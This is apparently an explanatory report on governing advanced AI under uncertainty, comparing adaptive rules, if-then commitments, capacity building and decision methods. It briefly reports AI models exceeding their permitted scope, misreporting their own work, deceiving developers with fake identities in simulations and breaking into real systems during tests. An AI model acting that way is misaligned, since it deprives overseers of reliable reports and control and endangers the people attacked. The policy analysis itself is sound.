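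Xavier (2026) makes a broader case for adaptation in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. He starts from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. OECD scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a sharp acceleration, and the OECD does not think the evidence rules out any of them. Xavier therefore wants public bodies to track what AI systems can do, decide in advance which signs will trigger stricter controls, and review everything, including near misses, each quarter or half-year. He acknowledges that he has not tested the framework.

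The strongest argument for adaptation is that it lets people who disagree about AI's future adopt the same policy. Whether it is worth doing depends largely on how late the government acts, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or manageable. A strict rule adopted today would save 30 if AI is dangerous and cost 20 if it is manageable, so its expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5. A government could instead spend 2 on monitoring and adopt the rule only if danger appears. If the late rule still saved 24, the expected value would be 0.5 × 24 − 2 = 10. If it saved only 10, the expected value would be 3, and acting at once would have been better. Adaptation is better here as long as the late rule saves more than 14, which is nearly half of what the early rule would save.

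### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly adopted this approach through *if-then commitments*, promises to take a stated action once a model crosses a stated threshold. They resemble the switches the Dutch prepare in advance. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain that these commitments appeal mainly because a company can decide who will act and how without predicting when action will be needed.

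OpenAI followed such a commitment in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some work on its new model, Astra, perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Tests had suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model reached that level, and the company strengthened its protections before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It also limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

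Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in words quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and whether it truthfully reported what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). This time the model's behaviour, rather than greater ability, led to the decision.

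The decision is good evidence that a safety standard can stop a commercially valuable product. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some customers said they would switch to Anthropic. But Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company should not be making that decision. OpenAI's rivals could behave differently, and outsiders had to take its word that later versions, which it planned to build from the same base model, would be safer. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.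 An improvement on GPT-6 Astra would therefore not have been very reassuring either.

Companies can also revise their commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety laws. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right that a company learns things that justify changing its policy, but it can also use that flexibility to drop rules because they are inconvenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for both automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. These may be better than the old ones, but Anthropic can change them itself, whereas Dutch engineers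 cannot change the flood-safety target because parliament put it into law.

Mengesha and colleagues would have governments check and enforce these commitments. Companies currently set quite different thresholds, and nobody else can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

### How fast a rule would have to change

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to revise. The capability then grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during each revision. With a doubling time of six months, it grows 16-fold during a two-year revision but only twofold during a six-month one.

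METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a success rate of about 50%, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months. The table compares these doubling times with the time that some actual and proposed procedures take.

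| Procedure | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly review, as Xavier proposes | 6 | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | 48-fold | 860-fold |
| Average US workplace safety standard, 1981–2010 | 93 | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |

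The last figure comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which found that workplace standards took between 15 months and 19 years to write. The growth factors in the bottom row show that a procedure this slow could not keep a rule up to date if the rule named a level of capability. They are not forecasts, since a task ten million times longer than an hour would take a person more than a thousand years. The European Union had this problem with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could finish the law.

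AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, and a general duty, such as reporting serious accidents, needs little revision however capable AI becomes. But the adaptive view relies heavily on thresholds, which do need revision as AI becomes more capable.

A commitment made in advance reduces the delay because officials don't have to write a rule after the danger appears. They only have to notice that a model has crossed the threshold and carry out the planned response. If that takes eight months and the capability doubles every four months, the capability will grow fourfold over that time. As with the Dutch barrier, the response therefore has to be triggered early, so the threshold must be set at a quarter of the capability level at which protection must be ready.

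The right trigger depends heavily on the doubling time. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate concerned a different measure, but if task length also started growing twice as fast, its doubling time would fall from four months to two. The capability would then grow 16-fold in eight months, so officials who had set the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level would finish their response when the capability was four times that level. They could set the trigger at a sixteenth to be safe, but would then restrict many harmless models.

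### When the monitoring fails

These calculations assume that somebody can measure the capability. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR had to rely on other evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In February, Anthropic's existing tests had already become too easy, and its judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case.

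Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious weakness for an adaptive policy, because a low rating that rests on limited capability will become outdated as capability grows, and the monitoring might not reveal when that happens.

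Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a threshold has been crossed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version of the report that the true figure might well be higher. METR's estimate for October was about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. If the capability doubled every four months, it would have almost doubled by then.

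Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be useful to rivals. But the redactions mean that a legislature that wants to act on the assessment has to rely on the judgement of one small organisation.

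Ordinary mistakes cause trouble too. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on 133 million contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Outside review evidently helped, but the fourth incident was seven months old by the time anyone noticed it.

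Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans for independent auditing have advanced faster than the science. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Dutch planners, by contrast, know how to measure the height of the sea, even though they may disagree about how fast it will rise.

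### Institutions that can still learn

Adaptive governance tolerates mistakes because people can correct them. Someone with a security mindset would ask what has to keep working for that correction to happen. Somebody must collect the data, officials must have time to read them, a legislature or agency must be able to act, and courts must enforce the new rule. A rocky transition could damage any of these when it is most needed. If AI-written lawsuits overwhelmed the courts, as Hammond fears, even an updated rule would go unenforced.

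Even an ordinary political dispute can stop a government from collecting data. The US government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not agreed on its funding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not carry out the October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. A government that had promised to help workers once unemployment passed a certain level would have had no October figure to check against that level.

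Planners could prepare for this by using a second measure from a different organisation, such as payroll tax receipts, and deciding beforehand what happens if the main one is missing. They could also make protection start automatically. At the Maeslant barrier, a computer closes the gates when it predicts dangerously high water, so Rotterdam doesn't depend on an official making a decision during a storm. An automatic rule can misfire, and closing the gates unnecessarily holds up ships. Automation is safest where a false alarm would do little harm, as with temporary help for people who have lost their jobs, and riskier where it would shut down a service that hospitals use.

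Some mistakes cannot be undone, such as the open release of a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. The argument for precaution is much stronger in these cases, and an adaptive government could reasonably restrict such releases while leaving most other uses of AI open to experiment.

Adaptation also needs people who can respond. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, well before a model crosses a threshold, governments should know who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. They propose planning around the abilities a government would need in many different crises. By the time a threshold is crossed, it would be too late for an agency with no engineers and no legal powers to prepare a response.

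## Building government capacity before deciding on rules

Some writers want governments to spend the next few years building up their staff, information and legal authority, and to leave most decisions about rules until later. They value *optionality*, the ability to choose well later among many courses of action, and this ability depends on what people build now.

### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, whose objections to strict precaution came up earlier, call their strategy "radical optionality". (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who wrote with Hammond.) Winter and Bullock begin with four assumptions.

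1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military and civilian uses.
4. Institutions that can do this well take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

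If the third assumption is right, governments will regulate transformative AI sooner or later, and can only choose whether to do it well. The second assumption suggests that detailed rules written today would probably target the wrong things. The fourth means that a government that waits for certainty won't have the people to act once it is certain. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build capacity now and restrict very little.

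Winter and Bullock leave it to other writers to defend the first assumption, but their argument only requires it to be a real possibility. They support the third by pointing out that hardly anyone, even among libertarians, would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The fourth matters most, because without it governments could wait. They add that institutions are often slow to believe in exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off or shrink, while the industry grew by about 25% a year, enough to multiply output ninefold in ten years.

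Somebody could accept all four assumptions and still want to restrict AI immediately, so Winter and Bullock need a fifth premise, that early restriction would be expensive or misdirected. They support it with past failures, such as the 1992 law on digital audio recorders, and with their view that new technologies usually do more good than harm.

The strategy's main attraction is that it suits people with opposite forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would take over the development of advanced AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Winter and Bullock compare such a takeover to a student working through the night before an exam. If Aschenbrenner is right, the project will go better with experienced staff. The strategy also suits the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, who wants to keep development decentralised, because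 officials who understand the technology are less likely to think that a takeover is their only choice.

### What governments would build

| Measure | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a federal agency | Test results and security details | Spies may target the agency |
| Public transparency rules | Outside researchers can check companies' plans | Companies may have to reveal trade secrets |
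| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that a company would not volunteer | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| Government and independent evaluations | Evidence about models, and experienced testers | Few people have the skills |
| Security standards for AI companies | Dangerous models are harder to steal | Companies have to pay for the protection |
| Faster hiring and better pay | Experts already in place in an emergency | Private companies pay far more |
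| No early ban on state AI laws | A fallback if Congress does nothing | Rules may differ between states |

Most of these would cost AI companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, which shows that capacity based on an executive order can disappear after the next election.

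Whistleblower protection matters because a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, leaving a worried employee with no violation to report. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law.

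Security standards directly preserve a company's option to delay a release when it discovers a dangerous ability in its model. Delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock propose that the government write voluntary standards and then require its contractors to meet them.

One proposal for evaluations is to give CAISI, the US federal testing body, a permanent legal basis and more money, and to subsidise independent testers. CAISI's British counterpart currently receives about ten times as much funding. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

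Winter and Bullock base their position on state laws on how rarely Congress acts. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, they note, so it would probably neither have reversed the moratorium nor passed federal rules to replace the state ones. The issue returned in 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican negotiated for months, according to LawAI. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, FedScoop reported. It would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would therefore have strengthened the federal government while removing state laws as a fallback. By December, none of the three main bills on advanced AI would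 have overridden stronger state laws.

Some people would rather leave most AI regulation to government-licensed private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Bullock (2026) considers this compatible with radical optionality. This approach would still need a capable public office to tell strict private regulators from those that approve everything.

### Institutions, drafts and rehearsals

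Watney cites this strategy and agrees with it, but is more interested in what makes an institution good at its job. He wants institutions to be "wise", so that they judge well under uncertainty and know what they do not know, and "capable", with the legal authority, money and technical staff to do what they decide. As an example of incapacity, he mentions that officials accidentally created a months-long loophole in the enforcement of American chip export controls.

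Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year. He blames the absence of such a CAISI largely on inertia and lack of political interest. He also proposes an accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which reconstructs plane crashes. Another proposal is an "observatory" that would spend heavily on computing to see how dangerous the strongest models could become in carefully controlled tests. If it found a danger before ordinary users could reach it, people would have longer to prepare. Because there may be no time for years of trial and error, he suggests giving two or three organisations the same task and seeing which approach works.

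Watney also wants people to write policies before anyone is ready to pass them. Otherwise, he fears, Congress will respond to the next crisis with symbolic measures or rules written by industry. The proposals should include the legal text and explain how an agency would carry them out. This brings back part of the forecasting problem, because drafters must guess what the crisis will look like. Drafts with few specifics about the technology would be most likely to remain useful if that guess is wrong.

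*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts more weight on emergencies. It recommends that the federal government build up what it calls situational awareness (noticing new dangers), policy agility (changing policy quickly) and incident response. For incident response, it recommends regular exercises with AI companies, updated response plans and a formal review after each incident. It also recommends that officials plan now for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. This is close to a pure example of optionality, because the government would prepare for compulsory testing without committing to require it.

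Egan and her co-authors support the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation and present readiness as a way to protect it. They fear that an AI disaster could provoke a backlash like the one that set back nuclear power for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. People who expect AI to turn out well therefore have a self-interested reason to want a competent regulator.

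Most of these proposals would help governments oversee AI developers more than they would help the courts, tax offices and unemployment agencies that Hammond expects AI to overload. CAISI might warn that AI agents had become capable lawyers, but its staff could not hear the extra cases that resulted. Watney comes closest to addressing these other agencies' needs. He lists labour, drug trials and building permits among the areas that need better institutions, and argues that the same foundations support all of them. He is partly right, because easier hiring would help every agency, but a court with a backlog mostly needs judges and clerks.

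### Is almost any spending worthwhile?

Winter and Bullock call their strategy radical because they think governments should devote an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital to it. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it a thousand times over.

That depends on the size of the benefit. To break even on average, a measure with a 5% chance of working has to be worth 20 times its cost if it works. To repay its cost a thousandfold, it has to be worth 20,000 times its cost. For one year of Watney's $84 million CAISI, that would be about $1.7 trillion, which is conceivable if it helped to prevent a disaster. For a $10 billion programme, it would be $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

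The claim also leaves out other uses for the money. Suppose two programmes cost $1 billion each. One has a 5% chance of saving $100 billion, an expected saving of $5 billion. The other has a 50% chance of saving $40 billion, an expected saving of $20 billion. Both are easily worth their cost, but a government that could afford only one would give up $15 billion in expected savings by choosing the first. A rich country could probably find the money for both, but it would have more trouble finding enough engineers, and a Congress that passes 27 laws in a year has limited political capital. The same reasoning would support almost unlimited spending on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

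Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but their 5% example assumes that a failed measure only wastes money. A measure can also make the transition worse, and enormous stakes magnify harm as much as benefit. If a measure has a 5% chance of improving the transition and a 6% chance of making it worse by the same amount, a government should reject it even if it is free. A reporting rule, for example, could backfire by gathering descriptions of every leading model's weaknesses in one office, where hackers could steal them. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers stole records on more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel agency.

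Winter and Bullock's argument for spending is in some tension with their criticism of precaution. They do not accept that a small chance of an infinite loss is enough to justify restricting AI, yet their own argument also multiplies a small chance by enormous stakes. They can fairly reply that taxpayers lose much less from a wasted budget than society loses from a wrongly banned technology. That justifies accepting weaker evidence, but a government still needs some reason to think that a measure will help more often than it harms.

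For now, the disagreement makes little practical difference. Egan and her co-authors report that four technology companies expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, nearly 4,000 times what Watney wants for CAISI each year. Governments could spend far more than they do now without getting close to the point where "almost unlimited" would matter.

### When restricting now is better

An invented example shows why capacity can be worth more than either an early restriction or none. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that AI will prove dangerous enough to need restricting. Restricting it now costs 4 in lost benefits whether or not the danger comes. Doing nothing costs 20 if it comes. Building capacity costs 1 and lets the government restrict AI later, at a cost of 4, only if it needs to. The expected losses are:

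- restrict now: 4
- do nothing: 0.3 × 20 = 6
- build capacity: 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2

Building capacity is the best choice because there is a 70% chance that the government will never need a restriction. With the same costs, it remains the best choice for any probability of danger between about 6% and 75%, so people who disagree greatly about the danger of AI could still agree to build capacity.

But this assumes that a prepared government always acts in time. Let *q* be the probability that it fails to when the danger comes. The expected loss from building capacity is then 1 + 0.3 × [4(1 − *q*) + 20*q*], which simplifies to 2.2 + 4.8*q*. If *q* is above 0.375, the loss is more than 4, and restricting AI now would be better. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

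| Assumption | Restricting now is better if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.375 |
| The probability of danger is 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Unrestricted danger costs 200 | 0.03 |
| Restricting now costs 5, because early rules are clumsier | 0.58 |
| A restriction adopted now has a one-in-four chance of missing the danger | 0.69 |

Supporters of capacity and supporters of precaution disagree mainly about whether a prepared government can be trusted to act. They could use the same estimates of the danger and of the losses from restriction, and still choose differently for this reason. The required reliability rises steeply with the stakes. If the danger would cause a loss of 200, a prepared government must act in time in at least 97% of cases. Somebody who fears human extinction can therefore reasonably find capacity inadequate, while somebody who fears a severe but temporary crisis prefers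 it. The last two rows favour Winter and Bullock, who think that early rules usually miss their target.

There are good reasons to worry about *q*. Officials may disagree about whether the danger has arrived, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that similar disagreements over thresholds have blocked joint action on climate change. By then, AI companies may also be richer and better able to resist restrictions. The slow withdrawal of Makena shows that evidence and legal authority may not be enough for prompt action. Radical optionality has no general rule for when to stop preparing and start restricting, although the if-then commitments that Winter and Bullock recommend could supply one in particular cases. Governments can also go too far, and Bullock concedes that officials might abuse their new powers.

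### Choosing measures without a forecast

The example needs a probability of danger, which perhaps nobody can supply. *Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described *robust decision making*, a method for such situations. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, rather than following the usual approach of forecasting the future and then looking for the best plan.

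1. They agree with the decision-makers on the possible plans, the uncertain factors and what would count as success.
2. They use a computer to test a plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors.
3. They work out what the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, test it again, and show the decision-makers what each version gives up.

RAND researchers later applied a numerical version of the security mindset to the long-term plan of a water agency east of Los Angeles, testing it against 200 possible futures. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall fell sharply, imported water became scarcer than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. To decide whether to protect against that combination, for example by storing more water underground, the agency only had to judge whether it was likely enough to justify the cost, not estimate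 its exact probability.

Decision-makers still need a rule for choosing among plans that fail in different futures. The losses in the earlier example show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Choice | No danger | Danger, and a prepared government would act in time | Danger, and a prepared government would fail to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
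| Build capacity | 1 | 5 | 21 |

*Minimax* is the maximin rule applied to losses, and here it favours restricting AI now. *Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best choice for the same future. It favours building capacity if planners ignore the last column, because capacity is then never more than 1 worse than the best choice. If they include that column, capacity can be 17 worse, so the rule favours restricting now. The disagreement about whether governments will act in time therefore remains even when nobody assigns probabilities.

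A *no-regret measure* is worth its cost in every scenario considered. None of the three choices qualifies, since even building capacity wastes 1 if the danger never comes. Building capacity could qualify if the new staff did enough other useful work, such as helping agencies buy better software.

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues piloted their proposal to plan around government abilities. They were dissatisfied with official lists that rank risks by likelihood and impact. Britain's list, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

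They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the scenarios that came to mind, they picked three yes-or-no features, or *axes*, for each kind and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had the technology, and whether a person had to approve the decisive action. American emergency planners had earlier worked without such a method, and 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they drew up.

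The team described 65 government capabilities, each as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For each scenario, the raters asked whether it created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The same ratings could be used with different decision rules. The pilot's no-regret rule counted the scenarios in which a capability was needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. The team also used a version of minimax to look for capabilities with no substitute, so that a single gap would not ruin the whole response.

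The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. But under a stricter rule, which counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system in use qualified in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, but it rarely ends a crisis by itself.

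All but one of the 13 capabilities generally required advance preparation. Governments could improvise more of what they needed in biological and cyber crises, where they already have relevant agencies, than in crises over control or power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response would work about 54% of the time. In the earlier example, *q* would then be 0.46, high enough to make restricting AI now the better choice. If each worked 97% of the time, *q* would fall to about 0.31, and building capacity first would again be the better choice.

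The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that these rankings are right, and the team treats the rankings as tentative. The team chose the scenarios and made the ratings itself, without a wider panel of experts. Because all scenarios get equal weight, the mix of scenarios determines what counts most, as the team acknowledges. Every scenario is a crisis, so the no-regret ranking does not cover futures without one. It also does not compare monetary costs, and the ratings do not cover when a government should start building each capability.

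Two of the team's recommendations would cost very little and seem sensible even if the rankings change. Governments could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check in advance which companies, regulators and allies would have to work together.

### Lead times

The SAFE AI Act shows how long building capacity can take even after legislators agree on what they want. House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, with fines for violations and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

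The bill would both build government capacity and restrict AI companies. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI require limits on how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, but the bill would leave that decision for later, which is largely consistent with radical optionality. Winter and Bullock would probably be less supportive of the binding safety standards that models would have to meet before release.

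Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in July 2027, the measures would start in January 2029. Over those 18 months, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months, or about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, the two rates METR has estimated.

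The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. For up to a year and a half, the Commerce Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might not have the evaluators needed to recognise one. Winter and Bullock recommend gathering information first, and they deliberately left broad emergency powers off their list. Starting with the emergency power, as the sponsors do, makes sense if the danger is close, because a crude way to stop a model may be better than none. But it also makes the Secretary more likely to stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

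Some of the delay is unavoidable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten the delay by giving CAISI more money before agreeing on the rest of the bill. It could also introduce reporting duties early, because the leading companies already write safety plans and publish them under California law.

Delay also weakens the case for building capacity instead of restricting AI. Suppose a government needs three years to build its capacity, and the danger, if it comes, is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A government that starts today will be unready in 30% of the dangerous cases, so *q* is at least 0.3. With *q* at 0.3, its expected loss is 3.64, below the 4 it would lose by restricting AI now. If it starts a year later, *q* rises to 0.4 and the expected loss to 4.12, so restricting AI at the outset would have been better.

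A government could also restrict AI for the three years it needs to prepare. If the loss from restriction builds up evenly over the ten years, the loss for those three years is 1.2. The government loses 1 from building capacity, plus either 1.2 from the temporary restriction if the danger never comes or 4 if it does. The expected loss is 1 + 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.04, lower than for either policy alone. The government would have to finish preparing on time and then lift the restriction to get this result.

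## The view that change will be gradual enough for ordinary policy

The case for building government capacity quickly depends on a real chance that AI will transform society within about ten years. Some researchers expect the change to take several decades, as electrification did, which would leave time for ordinary lawmaking. Others make no such forecast but think that courts and existing statutes can handle most problems as they appear, and that early plans usually address the wrong problems. Both groups still support some government preparation.

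### Four stages between a new method and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Their term "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

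| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models | Limited computing power, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Products must work reliably, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong |
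| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Firms, laws and social norms may have to change |

Mistakes can have serious consequences in fields such as medicine, so new methods spread slowly there. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was drawing on diagnoses doctors had already made.

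Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. The large gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

A hypothetical example shows why faster research might make little difference. Suppose a new method takes 2 years to invent and 3 to turn into products, and firms then take 5 years to adopt it and 20 to reorganise around it, for a total of 30 years. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only to 28.2 years. If AI also sped up product development tenfold, the total would still be 25.5 years. It could fall below ten years only if firms also took less time to adopt the method and reorganise around it.

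In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that neither a breakthrough in capability nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's opinion of their view. They also doubt that people can plan for AI's social effects in detail. Many experts warned that AI would soon manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared, while few foresaw that some users would develop delusions after long conversations with flattering chatbots. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI's technical progress up to 2026 with remarkable accuracy, but his forecasts of its social effects were mostly wrong, and Hammond's forecast had a similar weakness.

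### Permissionless innovation and existing law

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on slow diffusion. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that governments should let people try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread Statement. Thierer would deal with most harm afterwards, through lawsuits, contracts and consumer protection law, which already apply to new products. He thinks policies designed around worst cases prevent many of the best outcomes, and that nobody notices the loss because the inventions were never made.

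His favourite example is the internet, which the US government largely left to private companies in the 1990s. But officials limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they badly underestimated its value to everyone else.

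The internet is a less convincing example of liability at work. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so injured people often could not use the remedy Thierer recommends. Liability also does little about lawful disruption. A clerk who loses a job to software usually has nobody to sue, and liability can't help a court that is overloaded with valid lawsuits.

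Dean Ball also prefers to start with existing law, but he does not expect change to stay gradual. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he guesses that somebody will first build transformative AI between 2029 and 2035. He expects historians to call the decade to 2035 a renaissance, though many people may not enjoy living through it. This forecast is close to the favourable but rocky scenario, but he does not think it is reliable enough to justify expensive laws. He argues that regulation is path dependent, so a wrong guess written into law can last.

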